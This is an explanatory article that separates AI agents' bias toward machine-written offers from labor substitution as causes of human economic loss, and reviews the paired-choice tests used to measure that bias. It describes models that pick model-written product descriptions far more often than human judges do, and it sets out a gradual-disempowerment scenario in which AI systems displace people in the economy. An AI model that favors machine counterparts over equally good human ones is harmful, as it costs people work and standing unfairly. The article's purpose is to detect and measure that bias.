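# AI-favoring bias and labor substitution: how to tell two causes of human economic decline apart

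## Two ways people can lose ground to AI in the economy

People who sell goods or labor can lose income and standing to artificial intelligence in two ways. An AI system that chooses among sellers may pass over a person whose offer is as good as the one it picks. Or AI may do the work itself, better or at lower cost, so that nobody needs to buy it from a person. The two can look the same to the seller, because orders stop in both cases, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

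An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as buying, hiring or negotiating, either for someone or on its own account. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and respond to prose. For example, a program that picks running shoes, fills in the address and pays is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about the shoes is not. An agent's counterpart is the person or machine on the other side of its deal or choice.

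### Where AI already does the choosing

In shopping, AI mostly narrows the options and leaves the purchase to a person. On Cyber Monday 2026, AI services sent 91% more visits to US retail sites than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), and those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than visits from other sources. Adobe counted people clicking on links, but a shop that the assistant left out of its answer had no chance to sell to those buyers.

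Orders that an agent places from start to finish are much rarer. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the payment-fraud screening company Forter, counts only these orders and puts them at 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season, with more than half coming from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September. But the base was tiny. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025, so the agents' share comes to roughly one dollar in two thousand. Trust may be part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to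 handle transactions for them.

AI use has gone further in hiring. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) also reports that 82% of employers are wary of candidates who use AI. "Use AI to hire" can cover anything from drafting a job advertisement to ranking applicants, so at most 87% let a model choose among applicants. The freelance marketplace Upwork is a clearer case. In July 2025 it turned its assistant, Uma, into what it calls an AI work agent. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, Uma reviews proposals and conducts interviews for clients, and also helps freelancers draft their proposals. A recruiting version, still in beta, gives the client a shortlist of suggested freelancers, and Upwork advises clients always to review the results. A person makes the final choice, but may never consider freelancers who aren't on the shortlist.

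Such choices could also affect whose research gets read and cited. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models recommend a paper for a literature review based on its abstract, a task that a busy researcher might well give to an AI assistant.

### A copywriter loses work twice

For example, a freelance copywriter might sell product descriptions and blog posts through an online marketplace. She is an unassisted person because she writes her proposals without an AI model. A shoe retailer posts a job, and the retailer's agent reads forty proposals and forwards five. Her proposal matches a rival's in price, samples, delivery date and track record, but the rival, also a person, had a language model write the proposal. The agent forwards the rival's proposal and drops hers. It would have forwarded hers and dropped the rival's if the model had written hers instead.

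This is AI-favoring bias, an AI agent's tendency to choose a machine counterpart or a machine-written offer, or treat it better, when the human alternative is equally good. In the shoe retailer's case, the agent favored the machine-written prose, and the money still went to a person. If the rival had been an AI copywriting service with the same price and quality, and the agent had picked it for being a machine, that would also be AI-favoring bias, but no person would have earned anything.

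The agent's choice suggests bias if the two proposals were equally good, but if the machine-written one explained more clearly what the retailer would get, the agent had a sound reason to forward it. Laurito and colleagues therefore compared the models' choices with human judges' choices and found that, on average, the models picked the machine-written pitch more often than the people did.

Some months later the copywriter loses a regular client, a garden-supply firm that used to buy twenty product descriptions a month. The manager has tried a language model, finds the text good enough and pays a fraction of her rate for it. No agent has ranked her against anyone, because the firm has stopped buying human copy and there are no proposals to rank. This is labor substitution, in which AI takes over paid work from people because it does the work better or at lower cost. The model's copy can even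 be somewhat worse than hers if the saving is large enough.

Freelancers are a natural place to look for early substitution because companies can let their contracts expire without severance or any formal process, and because their work tends to come in well-defined tasks, such as a blog post or a logo, that language models handle well (Ramp, *AI's first substitution*). In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used records from Ramp's expense-management platform to study whether firms were replacing labor with AI. The study found that between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of business spending that went to online labor marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to AI model providers rose from zero to 2.85% (Slashdot, *New Study Tracks How Businesses Quietly Replaced Freelancers With AI Tools*).

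A firm's accounts would look like this if it were replacing freelancers with AI. The totals alone do not prove substitution, because firms may have cut their freelance budgets for other reasons too. Most of the new AI spending must also have come from somewhere else, since it is more than four times the share that the marketplaces started with.

If the shoe retailer's agent were perfectly impartial, the copywriter would have the same chance at that job as her rival. She would still lose the garden-supply job to an impartial agent because of her price. An agent's involvement therefore doesn't reliably show which cause is at work. When an agent buys from a machine seller because the machine is cheaper for the same quality, its choice is impartial, and the person who loses the sale loses it to labor substitution.

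### What "decline" can mean

When people lose ground, four things can decline. Their income can fall. Their share of the economy can fall even while their income rises. They can get fewer deals, which need not lower their income if the remaining deals pay better. And they can lose standing, meaning that others no longer accept them as worth dealing with, regardless of what a given deal would earn.

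Workers' total income can rise while their share of output falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them, about the share of US output that has gone to labor for over a century. If the economy then grows to 400 and total wages rise to 120, workers earn twice as much, but their share halves to 30%. If their share fell to 10% instead, total wages would be 40, and workers would be poorer in an economy four times as large. Total wages fall whenever labor's share shrinks by a larger factor than the economy grows.

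*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction in its account of the economy. Under relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but lose economic influence compared with AI systems. Labor's share of output drifts toward zero, and people live on capital they own, government transfers or a universal basic income. The economy thrives by the usual measures, but more and more of its activity serves AI operations, and AI systems make more of the decisions about where resources go.

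Absolute disempowerment is the harsher case, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. AI systems may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output grows. Producers may stop making resource-intensive goods for people because they account for too little of the spending. People may also become unable to take any meaningful part in economic decisions because markets move too fast or grow too complex for them to follow.

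A smaller relative share of the economy does not necessarily harm people. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing. People who own land, businesses or investments can trade using those assets without selling their labor, as retirees do now. On this view, absolute living standards are what matter, and a falling share only means that someone else's part of the economy is growing faster.

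Kulveit and colleagues grant that relative disempowerment might leave the quality of life no lower than today. They still count it as a great loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own chosen ends. They also doubt that this quality of life would last. A state funded by AI profits would no longer need its citizens' taxes, so it would have less reason to answer to them, while they would depend on it for their income. The human share of capital may also shrink if AI systems manage capital better than people do. The disagreement is therefore about whether property rights and transfers would hold once the people who rely on them had little bargaining power. The aristocrats are weak evidence on that point, since the economy that overtook them still ran on human labor.

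A government payment could replace the income the copywriter lost at both the shoe retailer and the garden-supply firm, but it would not restore her standing or put her on anyone's shortlist.

### The gate tax and the closed market

How much harm AI-favoring bias could do depends on what people can do to get around it. Laurito and colleagues describe two scenarios that differ mainly in whether people can still get the writing tools that the choosers favor.

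In the scenario that Laurito and colleagues call conservative, AI stays mostly in the role of an assistant. Companies and institutions use it to sort large volumes of pitches, and it favors those written with help from a strong language model. People can avoid being passed over by paying for such a model, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a gate tax. This tax hurts those who cannot pay it, which widens the existing divide between people with and without good access to technology. It also hurts those who do pay, because they spend money to make up for a defect in someone else's software.

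Such a tax could arise on Upwork. According to Eurofound, freelancers on the Basic plan get a limited number of queries to Uma each week, while those on the Freelancer Plus plan get unlimited use. If Uma's shortlists favored proposals that a model had drafted, part of the price of Freelancer Plus would be a gate tax. If the help simply made proposals clearer, the price would be an ordinary business expense, like a good camera for a photographer. We would have to test the shortlists to find out which it is. Given the employers' wariness in O'Bannon's figures, the copywriter might also pay for machine prose to get past the agent and then put off the person who reads the shortlist.

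In the other scenario, which Laurito and colleagues label speculative, AI agents act independently in the economy, alongside firms built around their own proprietary models. These agents and firms keep the best text generation to themselves, so people can no longer buy it to get past the bias. Agents that favor machine-written offers then deal more and more with one another, which marginalizes people as a class. Stripe's figure of one dollar in two thousand suggests that consumer shopping is far from this scenario, though it measures only orders that agents place for people.

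Neither outcome requires bias. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the digital divide could widen, and AI agents could come to deal mainly with each other, without any defect in how the agents judge offers. If machine counterparts were faster, cheaper and more reliable, an impartial agent would also end up dealing mostly with machines. An observer who saw only the segregated market could not tell whether bias or these advantages had produced it.

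Early bias can also create a real difference later. Each time an agent wrongly passes over the copywriter, she misses out on a job and a review. After a year of this, even an impartial agent would rank her below her rival, because her record would be weaker. Laurito and colleagues describe such effects as cumulative disadvantage, and add that lost earnings may cut people off from capital. A test of the agent run only at the end of that year could find no bias.

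### Why the cause decides the remedy

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, worked on both papers, but the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on AI-favoring bias and would hold even if every agent judged every offer fairly. Its central driver is "more competitive machine alternatives to humans" in almost every social function, which in the economy means labor substitution. Kulveit and colleagues do expect AI to make more decisions about hiring, suppliers and product recommendations, and AI-favoring bias in those decisions could speed up the substitution.

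AI could replace people even in some jobs that it does no better than they do. Employers of people must account for minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Part of AI's price advantage may therefore come from the law rather than the technology, and a government could change that part.

Mistaking one cause for the other can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a regulator blames bias for the copywriter's troubles and orders marketplaces to correct their agents. That helps her with the shoe retailer but not with the garden-supply firm. If the regulator goes further and makes agents favor human sellers even where machines offer the same quality for less, buyers pay more, and the rule in effect subsidizes human labor. Now suppose the regulator blames substitution and pays for her to retrain as a bookkeeper. If the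 agents that screen bookkeepers also favor machine-written applications, she will face the same bias in her new trade.

Competition policy also involves a trade-off. The economist Gary Becker showed that under perfect competition the effect of biased employers disappears over time; a retailer whose agent keeps turning away good, cheap copywriters loses money by doing so. Laurito and colleagues cite this result alongside later models in which market frictions or limited rationality allow bias to persist. Competition has the opposite effect on labor substitution. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it pushes firms to adopt AI, because firms that hold back fall behind their competitors. A regulator who made the copywriter's market more competitive might weaken the bias against her but also give her remaining clients a stronger reason to stop buying human copy.

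## Splitting a lost deal into price, quality and bias

Suppose the shoe retailer's agent turns down the copywriter and hires an AI copywriting service instead. The service may have been cheaper, its copy may have been better, or the agent may be biased toward machines. Several of these can be true at once, so anyone who wants to know how much each one cost her has to put them on a common scale. Economists have a standard formula for choices between rival products that does this. For an agent choosing between one AI offer and one human offer, the chance that it picks the AI offer is:

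P = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = s × A + b

exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. When x is zero, the agent is equally likely to pick either offer. As x grows, P approaches 100%.

A is the AI offer's advantage in dollars. It equals the net value of the AI offer minus the net value of the human offer, where net value is what the work is worth to the buyer minus the price and the cost of dealing with the seller. Since nobody can be certain what unfinished work will be worth, "worth" here means the best estimate that the agent's evidence supports.

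The term s is the agent's sensitivity to money. If s is 0.05 per dollar, a $20 advantage adds 1 to x, and an unbiased agent picks the AI offer 73% of the time. If s were ten times as large, the agent would pick it almost every time.

The last term, b, is the bias, meaning any pull toward the AI offer that remains when A is zero. A negative b means the chooser favors people.

The formula gives a probability because no investigator sees everything that affects a choice. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (Train, 2009) derives it by splitting an option's value to the chooser into a part the researcher can describe and a remainder the researcher treats as random. With AI agents, some of the randomness is real, because the same model can answer the same question differently on another run.

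Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, fitted a version of this formula to three AI shopping agents. They showed each agent eight products at a time in a mock online shop and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts, badges and positions on the page. All three agents preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more often reviewed. Position also mattered a great deal. For two of the agents, moving a product from the second row to the first made up for roughly a doubling of its price. An investigator who always lists the AI offer first would therefore mistake position bias for AI-favoring bias.

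### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The copywriter and the AI service each offer a set of product descriptions worth $100 to the retailer. The copywriter charges $60. The agent's s is 0.05 per dollar and its b is 0.8. For now, both sellers are equally easy to deal with.

| AI service's price | Bias | x | Chance that the AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | None | 0 | 50% |
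| $60 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| $20 | None | 2 | 88% |
| $20 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 94% |

In the second row the offers are equal in quality and price, so bias alone raises the AI's chance of winning the deal from 50% to 69%. To get back to an even chance, the copywriter has to improve her offer by b/s = 0.8/0.05 = $16. She would have to charge $44, giving up more than a quarter of her fee.

In the third row the agent is impartial, but the service charges $40 less, which adds 2 to x. The price estimates from Allouah and colleagues would give a similar figure, between 1.8 and 2.4 for a price cut from $60 to $20, although their agents were buying things like staplers and toothpaste.

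Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the equivalent of the $16 directly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sales line to one, and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the line "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth about 13% of the price, or $17 on a $130 item. They did not compare human and machine prose, but the same method would work for that.

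The results also show why a choice rate at equal prices isn't enough. GPT-4o picked a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time when prices were equal, but dropped it once it cost about 2% more. It picked "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72% of the time, but stuck with that choice up to a premium of about 22%. The simple formula can't produce this pattern because it assumes s stays the same whatever the pitch, and in these experiments some pitches made the model much less sensitive to price. An investigator should therefore measure the $16 by changing prices rather than infer it from the 69%.

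### The order problem

Bias and the lower price together raise the AI's chance from 50% to 94%, a gain of 44 points. How many of those points are due to bias?

If we add the bias first, the chance rises from 50% to 69%, so bias gets 19 points and the price cut gets the other 25. If we add the price cut first, the chance rises from 50% to 88%, so the price cut gets 38 points and bias gets 6. The arithmetic is correct either way, so a freelancers' union could report 19 points for bias while the marketplace reports 6.

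The two answers differ because P can't go above 100%. When the AI already wins 88% of the time, bias can add at most 12 percentage points.

One solution is to average each cause's contribution over the possible orders, which attributes 12.6 points to bias and 31.7 to price. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends this method for outcomes that do not simply add up. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. The shares always sum to the total, and a cause that never makes a difference has a share of zero. With two causes, there are only two orders to average. If quality and the cost of dealing with people also differ, there are four causes and 24 orders.

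Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, objects to dividing up the total this way. If a result takes two people working together, he argues, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. He would report what each cause does alone and list the interaction separately. In the example, bias alone adds 19 points and price alone adds 38. Together they add only 44, so the interaction is −13.

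The objection is easier to see with 100 jobs. Suppose the random part of each choice stays fixed while we change the price and the bias. With neither cause at work, the copywriter wins 50 jobs. With both, she wins 6. The 44 jobs she loses fall into these groups:

- 19 that either cause alone would have taken from her
- 19 that the price cut alone would have taken, but bias alone would not
- 6 that she loses only because both causes are present

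The averaging method splits the first and last groups evenly between bias and price. This is a reasonable convention when someone needs a single figure, such as for comparing markets. But it can mislead a regulator considering correcting the agent, because removing the bias alone would return only the 6 jobs in the last group.

### Bias matters most between close offers

The copywriter loses 19 jobs in 100 to the same bias when the offers are equal and 6 when the AI is $40 cheaper. If the AI's advantage were $100, she would lose less than one to bias. She also loses few jobs to bias when her own offer is far better. The loss peaks at just under 20 jobs when her offer is better by $8.

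These figures count jobs across the whole market. As a share of her own work, she loses more to bias at a $40 price gap than at equal prices. At the $40 gap, an impartial agent would give her 12 jobs in 100 and the biased one gives her 6, so she loses half of the jobs she would have kept despite the price gap. At equal prices, she loses 19 of 50, or 38%.

Tests for bias therefore need offers that are close in price and quality. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o decide on requests from people of different ages, genders and backgrounds. For many requests, the models almost always gave the same answer whoever was asking, apparently because the arguments on one side were so strong. The study therefore also reported results for the less clear-cut requests alone. An audit of the retailer's agent could miss a bias in the same way if every human offer cost three times as much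 as the AI's, because the agent would probably reject the human offers on price alone.

The split can therefore also change while the agent stays the same. If AI copy gets cheaper every year, bias will account for fewer and fewer lost jobs even though b stays constant.

### Taste, inference and mistaken belief

A b of 0.8 describes how the agent chooses, but not why. Economists who study discrimination between groups of people have worked on the same problem for decades, and they usually distinguish preferences from beliefs.

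In Becker's 1957 model, employers dislike hiring Black workers who are just as productive as others. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, calls this taste-based discrimination. The employer acts as if the worker cost more than the wage. Similarly, an agent with a b of 0.8 treats the copywriter's $60 as if it were $76, though it doesn't need to feel anything to do this. Laurito and colleagues call a tendency to favor machine prose a "brute" preference when it doesn't serve the task the model was given.

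In statistical discrimination, by contrast, the employer cares only about productivity but cannot observe it directly. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, the employer combines a noisy signal of the worker's ability, such as a test score, with the average for the worker's group. The noisier the signal, the more weight the employer gives to the group average.

Suppose both proposals suggest copy worth $100. The agent believes that AI copy is worth $100 on average and human copy $68, and it gives the proposal and the average equal weight. It therefore values the copywriter's work at $84, $16 less than the AI's. At equal prices it picks the AI 69% of the time, the same rate as the agent with the brute preference.

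Sellers with short records can also be at a disadvantage when group averages are equal. An AI service might have 5,000 reviews and the copywriter 30. If both records indicate work worth $100 and the average for all sellers is $80, the agent can value the service's work at $100 but should move its estimate of the copywriter's work toward $80. The same adjustment raises its estimates of poor copywriters, so the estimates average out across all copywriters. But a shortlist rewards only the highest estimates, and sellers with short records will rarely have those. Onuchic describes the same effect for wages, where the group with clearer signals earns more on average if pay rises ever more steeply with estimated ability.

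Kenneth Arrow added that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. In a later version of his argument by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, workers decide whether to pay for training that employers cannot observe. If employers expect little of a group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the low expectation proves correct. Copywriters who expect agents to give their proposals less weight might likewise stop spending time on good samples.

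All of this assumes that the beliefs are accurate, or become so. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that they may be wrong. If human copy is in fact worth $100 on average, the agent that assumed $68 undervalued it by mistake, not because it prefers machines.

Bohren and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a hiring experiment. Workers answered a set of questions, and participants acting as employers saw their profiles and said how much they would pay to hire each one. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When asked, the employers predicted that Americans would do much worse. After they learned the true averages, their offers moved toward correcting the error. A researcher who assumed that the employers had known the averages from the start would have concluded that they disliked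 hiring Americans.

Bohren and colleagues reviewed economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% accounted for mistaken beliefs in their analysis. They also showed that many combinations of preference and belief lead to the same choices, so the cause cannot be identified from choices alone. Matched offers can show that an agent treats people and machines differently, but finding out why requires further evidence.

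An investigator could likewise give the retailer's agent accurate figures on the quality of human and AI copy. If its choices change, it probably held a mistaken belief. If they don't, a brute preference is more likely, though the agent may also have ignored the figures. Similarly, when Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to ignore position, the position effect barely shrank.

In the formula, b covers brute preference and mistaken belief. Accurate inference goes into A, because a careful buyer with the same evidence would choose the same way. This may seem unfair to the copywriter, since her work is worth $100 and the agent marks it down because of what other people produce. Better evidence about her work would help her, but the agent has no bias to remove.

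### Cases that are hard to place

Dealing with a person can cost the buyer more than dealing with a machine. The copywriter may take a day to answer a question, ask for a call, and send an invoice that someone has to process, while the AI service delivers in a minute and charges a card. If the delay and extra work cost the retailer $10, the AI has a real $10 advantage even when its copy and price are the same as hers. This advantage is a cause of lost deals separate from price, quality and the agent's bias.

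Leaving this cost out makes the bias look larger than it is. Suppose again that the AI wins 69% of the time at equal prices. If $10 of the $16 gap is the cost of dealing with her, only $6 is bias, and b is 0.3 instead of 0.8. If both sellers were equally convenient, the AI would win 57% of the time. The cost can also be higher for the AI, since someone may have to check its copy for false claims about the shoes, and a person can be easier to hold to a promise.

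Style is harder to classify because it is sometimes good evidence of quality. A copywriter's proposal is a sample of her writing, so an agent that marks her down for a clumsy one is judging her work, but a plumber's proposal is weak evidence of how well he does his job. Laurito and colleagues made a similar distinction in an earlier version of their paper. They saw more room for sound inference from style in abstracts than in product descriptions, because the style of an abstract may be a fair sample of how the whole paper is written.

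Other inferences from style are much more doubtful. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared 19 models' ratings of texts in African American Vernacular English and standard American English. All 19 rated the African American Vernacular English texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less hireable, although the dialect has its own consistent grammatical rules. This dialect bias may also be part of AI-favoring bias. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models may favor machine prose partly because it lacks the marks of disadvantaged groups found in some human writing.

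People who use AI also complicate the accounts, because an agent might favor machine prose, machine sellers, or both. Suppose that $12 of the $16 comes from the prose and $4 from the seller being a machine. If the copywriter has a model write her proposal, she recovers the $12, and the AI's chance of winning at equal prices drops from 69% to 55%. The gate tax she pays for the model's help therefore has a ceiling of roughly $12 per bid, since she could cut her price by that amount instead.

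She may gain income at another copywriter's expense, but total human income then falls only by what people spend on the model. But if she also has the model write the product descriptions, she might do the work of five copywriters, and the other four would lose their jobs to labor substitution even though a person won every contract.

### What each cause predicts

An investigator can tell many of these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the AI offer still wins, though some of these changes are harder to make than they look.

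Rewriting a pitch with AI can change how persuasive it is as well as who wrote it. Allouah and colleagues had a model revise product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, and the products' market share rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. But the model had seen the rivals' market shares, so it may have found a better sales argument. Buecheler and colleagues found that even among twelve truthful, machine-written versions of one description, the premium that GPT-4o would accept ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. A test should therefore use several rewrites that all state the same facts.

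Hiding a seller's identity takes more than deleting a name or a label. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports that models respond strongly to signs of race, gender and age in how people write, and cites research in which models inferred such traits from a few word choices. An agent might similarly recognize machine prose from its wording.

People can be biased too. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) cites experiments in which consumers trusted AI experts less than human ones when they couldn't see what the AI was trying to achieve. If the AI loses its lead when a person chooses instead of an agent, the cause could be the agent's bias toward machines or the person's bias against them.

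Raising the AI's price mainly separates a price advantage from other causes. If the AI was winning only because it was cheaper, its lead disappears once prices are equal. Otherwise, it keeps some lead at equal prices until it costs enough extra to cancel the advantage ($16 in the example).

The table shows what happens to the AI offer's lead under each change, assuming that only one cause is at work.

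| Cause of the lead | Quality is equal and the agent can see it | AI rewrites the person's pitch | Identity is hidden | AI price rises to the person's | A human chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute preference for machine prose | Stays | Disappears | Stays | Stays | Shrinks or reverses |
| Brute preference for machine sellers | Stays | Stays | Disappears, unless style reveals the seller | Stays | Shrinks or reverses |
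| Mistaken belief about human work | Shrinks or disappears | Shrinks if the belief rests on style | Shrinks if the belief rests on the label | Stays | Shrinks, unless the human shares the belief |
| Accurate inference from style or averages | Disappears | Shrinks if it rests on style, which then becomes weaker evidence | Shrinks if it rests on the label, and the buyer chooses less well | Stays | Stays if the human uses the same evidence |
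| Cost of dealing with people | Stays | Stays | Shrinks, but the buyer still bears the cost | Stays | Stays |
| AI is cheaper | Stays | Stays | Stays | Disappears | Stays |
| AI's work is better | Disappears | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays if the human can see the difference |

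## Testing whether models prefer offers written by models

The simplest way to look for AI-favoring bias is a paired-choice test, in which researchers show a model two versions of the same offer, one written by a person and one by a language model, and record which it picks. Laurito and colleagues modeled their test on research into hiring discrimination. In a 2007 study, Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which sounded either Swedish or Arab, so a difference in the replies pointed to discrimination.

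Laurito and colleagues varied the prose instead of the name, and they did not tell the model who had written each version. Their test can therefore detect a preference for machine-written prose, but it can't show how an agent would treat the copywriter if her profile said she was human.

### Building the pairs

Hundreds of people wrote the human versions, which were descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models then wrote their own versions.

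It is hard to give a model the same facts as a person without showing it the person's wording. For products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features. The writing model was given only this list and the product's title, and wrote an advertisement to attract buyers. For papers, it read the full text without the abstract. For films, it was given only the title and year, so it had to get the plot from its training data. The human and model summaries of a film may therefore differ in content as well as style.

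Next, a model received both versions and a request like one a user might make. For products, it had to recommend one to a client, even if the two seemed functionally identical. For papers, it chose the one better suited to a literature review, and for films, the one to buy. It answered in free text, and a second query converted the answer into an item number. The model received each pair twice, in opposite orders.

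### What the models and people chose

Laurito and colleagues also gave the pairs to 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, without telling them who had written what. They measured bias as the gap between the models' choices and the people's, although the human baseline is rough because there were so few judges.

| Writer of the AI version | Item | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version | Gap in points |
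|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The result for products is the most striking because models and people tended to prefer opposite versions. Both groups preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human ones, but the models did so more often. GPT-3.5's writing was weaker, and the models chose it less often than GPT-4's in every case. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap between models and people.

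If the two versions of a product advertisement were equally good, a choice rate of 89% would correspond to a bias b of about 2.1 in the formula for splitting up a lost deal, compared with 0.8 for the agent in the invented copywriter example. The test never varied the price, so we can't convert the 2.1 into dollars.

### How position bias hides a preference

Llama 3.1 picked whichever product came first 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Qwen2.5 picked the first paper only 40% of the time.

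Showing each pair in both orders keeps this habit from helping either version, but the habit still pulls the result toward 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first item in 80% of its choices, whatever the text. In the other 20%, it judges the text and picks the AI version 90% of the time. Over 100 choices, this works out as follows:

- Position decides 80 choices. The AI version comes first in half of them, so it wins 40.
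- The text decides 20 choices, and the AI version wins 18.

The AI version wins 58 of 100 comparisons in total, although the model picks it nine times out of ten when it judges the text. An investigator who saw only the total might conclude that the model had a slight preference.

By the same arithmetic, the published figures could understate the preference. If GPT-4 picks the first film 73% of the time, position decides about 46 of every 100 choices. If it also picked AI film summaries 70% of the time, the models' average, it would be picking the AI version in 87% of the choices it made by judging the text.

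An investigator can check for position bias by comparing the model's answers when each pair is shown in both orders. If the model picks the same text both times, its choice depended on the text. If it picks the same position both times, its choice probably depended on position. Some of these same-position choices will be due to chance, since a model choosing at random would pick the same position twice for half of all pairs.

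Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, made this comparison for the 27 of the test's 75 combinations of writer, chooser and type of item that had detailed enough records. In the median combination, the model picked the same position both times for 40% of the items. Removing those items changed the AI version's share of wins by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42 at most. For example, when Llama 3.1 judged its own product descriptions, the share rose from 63% to 83%.

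Investigators also have to repeat the check whenever the model changes. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row of a shopping page in its preview version and the top row in its official release.

### Missing answers, length and sales talk

Sometimes a model makes no clear choice. Laurito and colleagues left these invalid answers out of their percentages and accepted invalid-answer rates of up to about 30%. If more than half of the answers were invalid, they changed the prompt. For an earlier version of the paper, they also dropped four small models. Three gave invalid answers more than 80% of the time, and the fourth picked the first option 89% of the time.

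Leaving out invalid answers does no harm if the model would have split those choices in the same way as the rest. But that may not be true. Žatuchin found three runs in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries using the same prompts:

| Invalid answers out of 500 | AI version's share of valid choices |
|---|---|
| 22 | 54% |
| 94 | 66% |
| 142 (the published run) | 70% |

In the published run, the AI version's share of all 500 choices could have been anywhere from 50%, if every missing choice had gone to the human version, to 79%, if every one had gone to the AI version. An investigator should report this range along with the percentage.

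Length can also distort the test. Without a limit, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. A longer abstract can cover more of the paper, which may be a good reason to pick it. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked for about as many words as the human abstract had, and the models came close. The product prompts in the earlier version set no limit, so length may explain part of the large gap in the product results.

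A model may also choose an advertisement for its sales talk, regardless of who wrote it. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examined how agents choose among software tools, such as weather services, by reading their descriptions. Adding a lot of unverifiable praise, such as "a world-class weather forecast tool", made agents about 43 points more likely to pick a tool. Adding a verifiable specification helped no more than that.

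Laurito and colleagues partly tested this explanation. In the earlier version, they also had the models write plain product listings, without the title or the instruction to attract buyers. Averaged across eight choosing models, GPT-4's text won 83% of the time with either prompt, while GPT-3.5's share fell from 67% to 61%. The instruction therefore made little difference to GPT-4's advantage, but GPT-4 may write sales copy without being asked. A stricter test would have a person and a model each write a plain version and a promotional version.

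### Do models favor their own prose?

If every model preferred its own style, the copywriter would have to find out which model the retailer's agent runs on and use that model to write her proposal, but if models share a preference for model-written prose, she could use any strong model.

The data from Laurito and colleagues can help answer this question because the same five models served as writers and choosers. For each kind of item, the results form a 5 × 5 table with one cell for every combination of writer and chooser. On the table's diagonal, each model judges its own text. Žatuchin rebuilt the three tables from the public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices, and fitted this formula to the AI version's share of wins in each cell:

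share = average + writer effect + chooser effect + own-model term

The writer effect measures how well a model's text does across all choosers. The chooser effect measures how strongly a model favors AI text, whoever wrote it. The own-model term applies only on the diagonal, where the writer and chooser are the same model, and measures self-preference, which is any extra share a model gives to its own text.

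The own-model term was +0.013 for products, −0.010 for papers and +0.054 for films. Pooled across the three, it was +0.019, or about two extra wins per 100 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to +0.046. To check this against chance, Žatuchin matched the choosers to the writers in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the term for each. Seventeen of the 120 arrangements gave a value at least as large, so the result is not distinguishable from zero.

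An own-model advantage of five points would have had a 97% chance of showing up in the tables, but one of three points or less could easily have gone unnoticed. Any such effect is small compared with the general preference for model-written text. All five choosers picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The model that wrote the text was also the one that picked it most often in only 4 of the 15 rows, and chance alone would give about 3.

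Žatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for machine-written text. He discloses a business interest in the question, since he runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Others can check his calculations against the public records.

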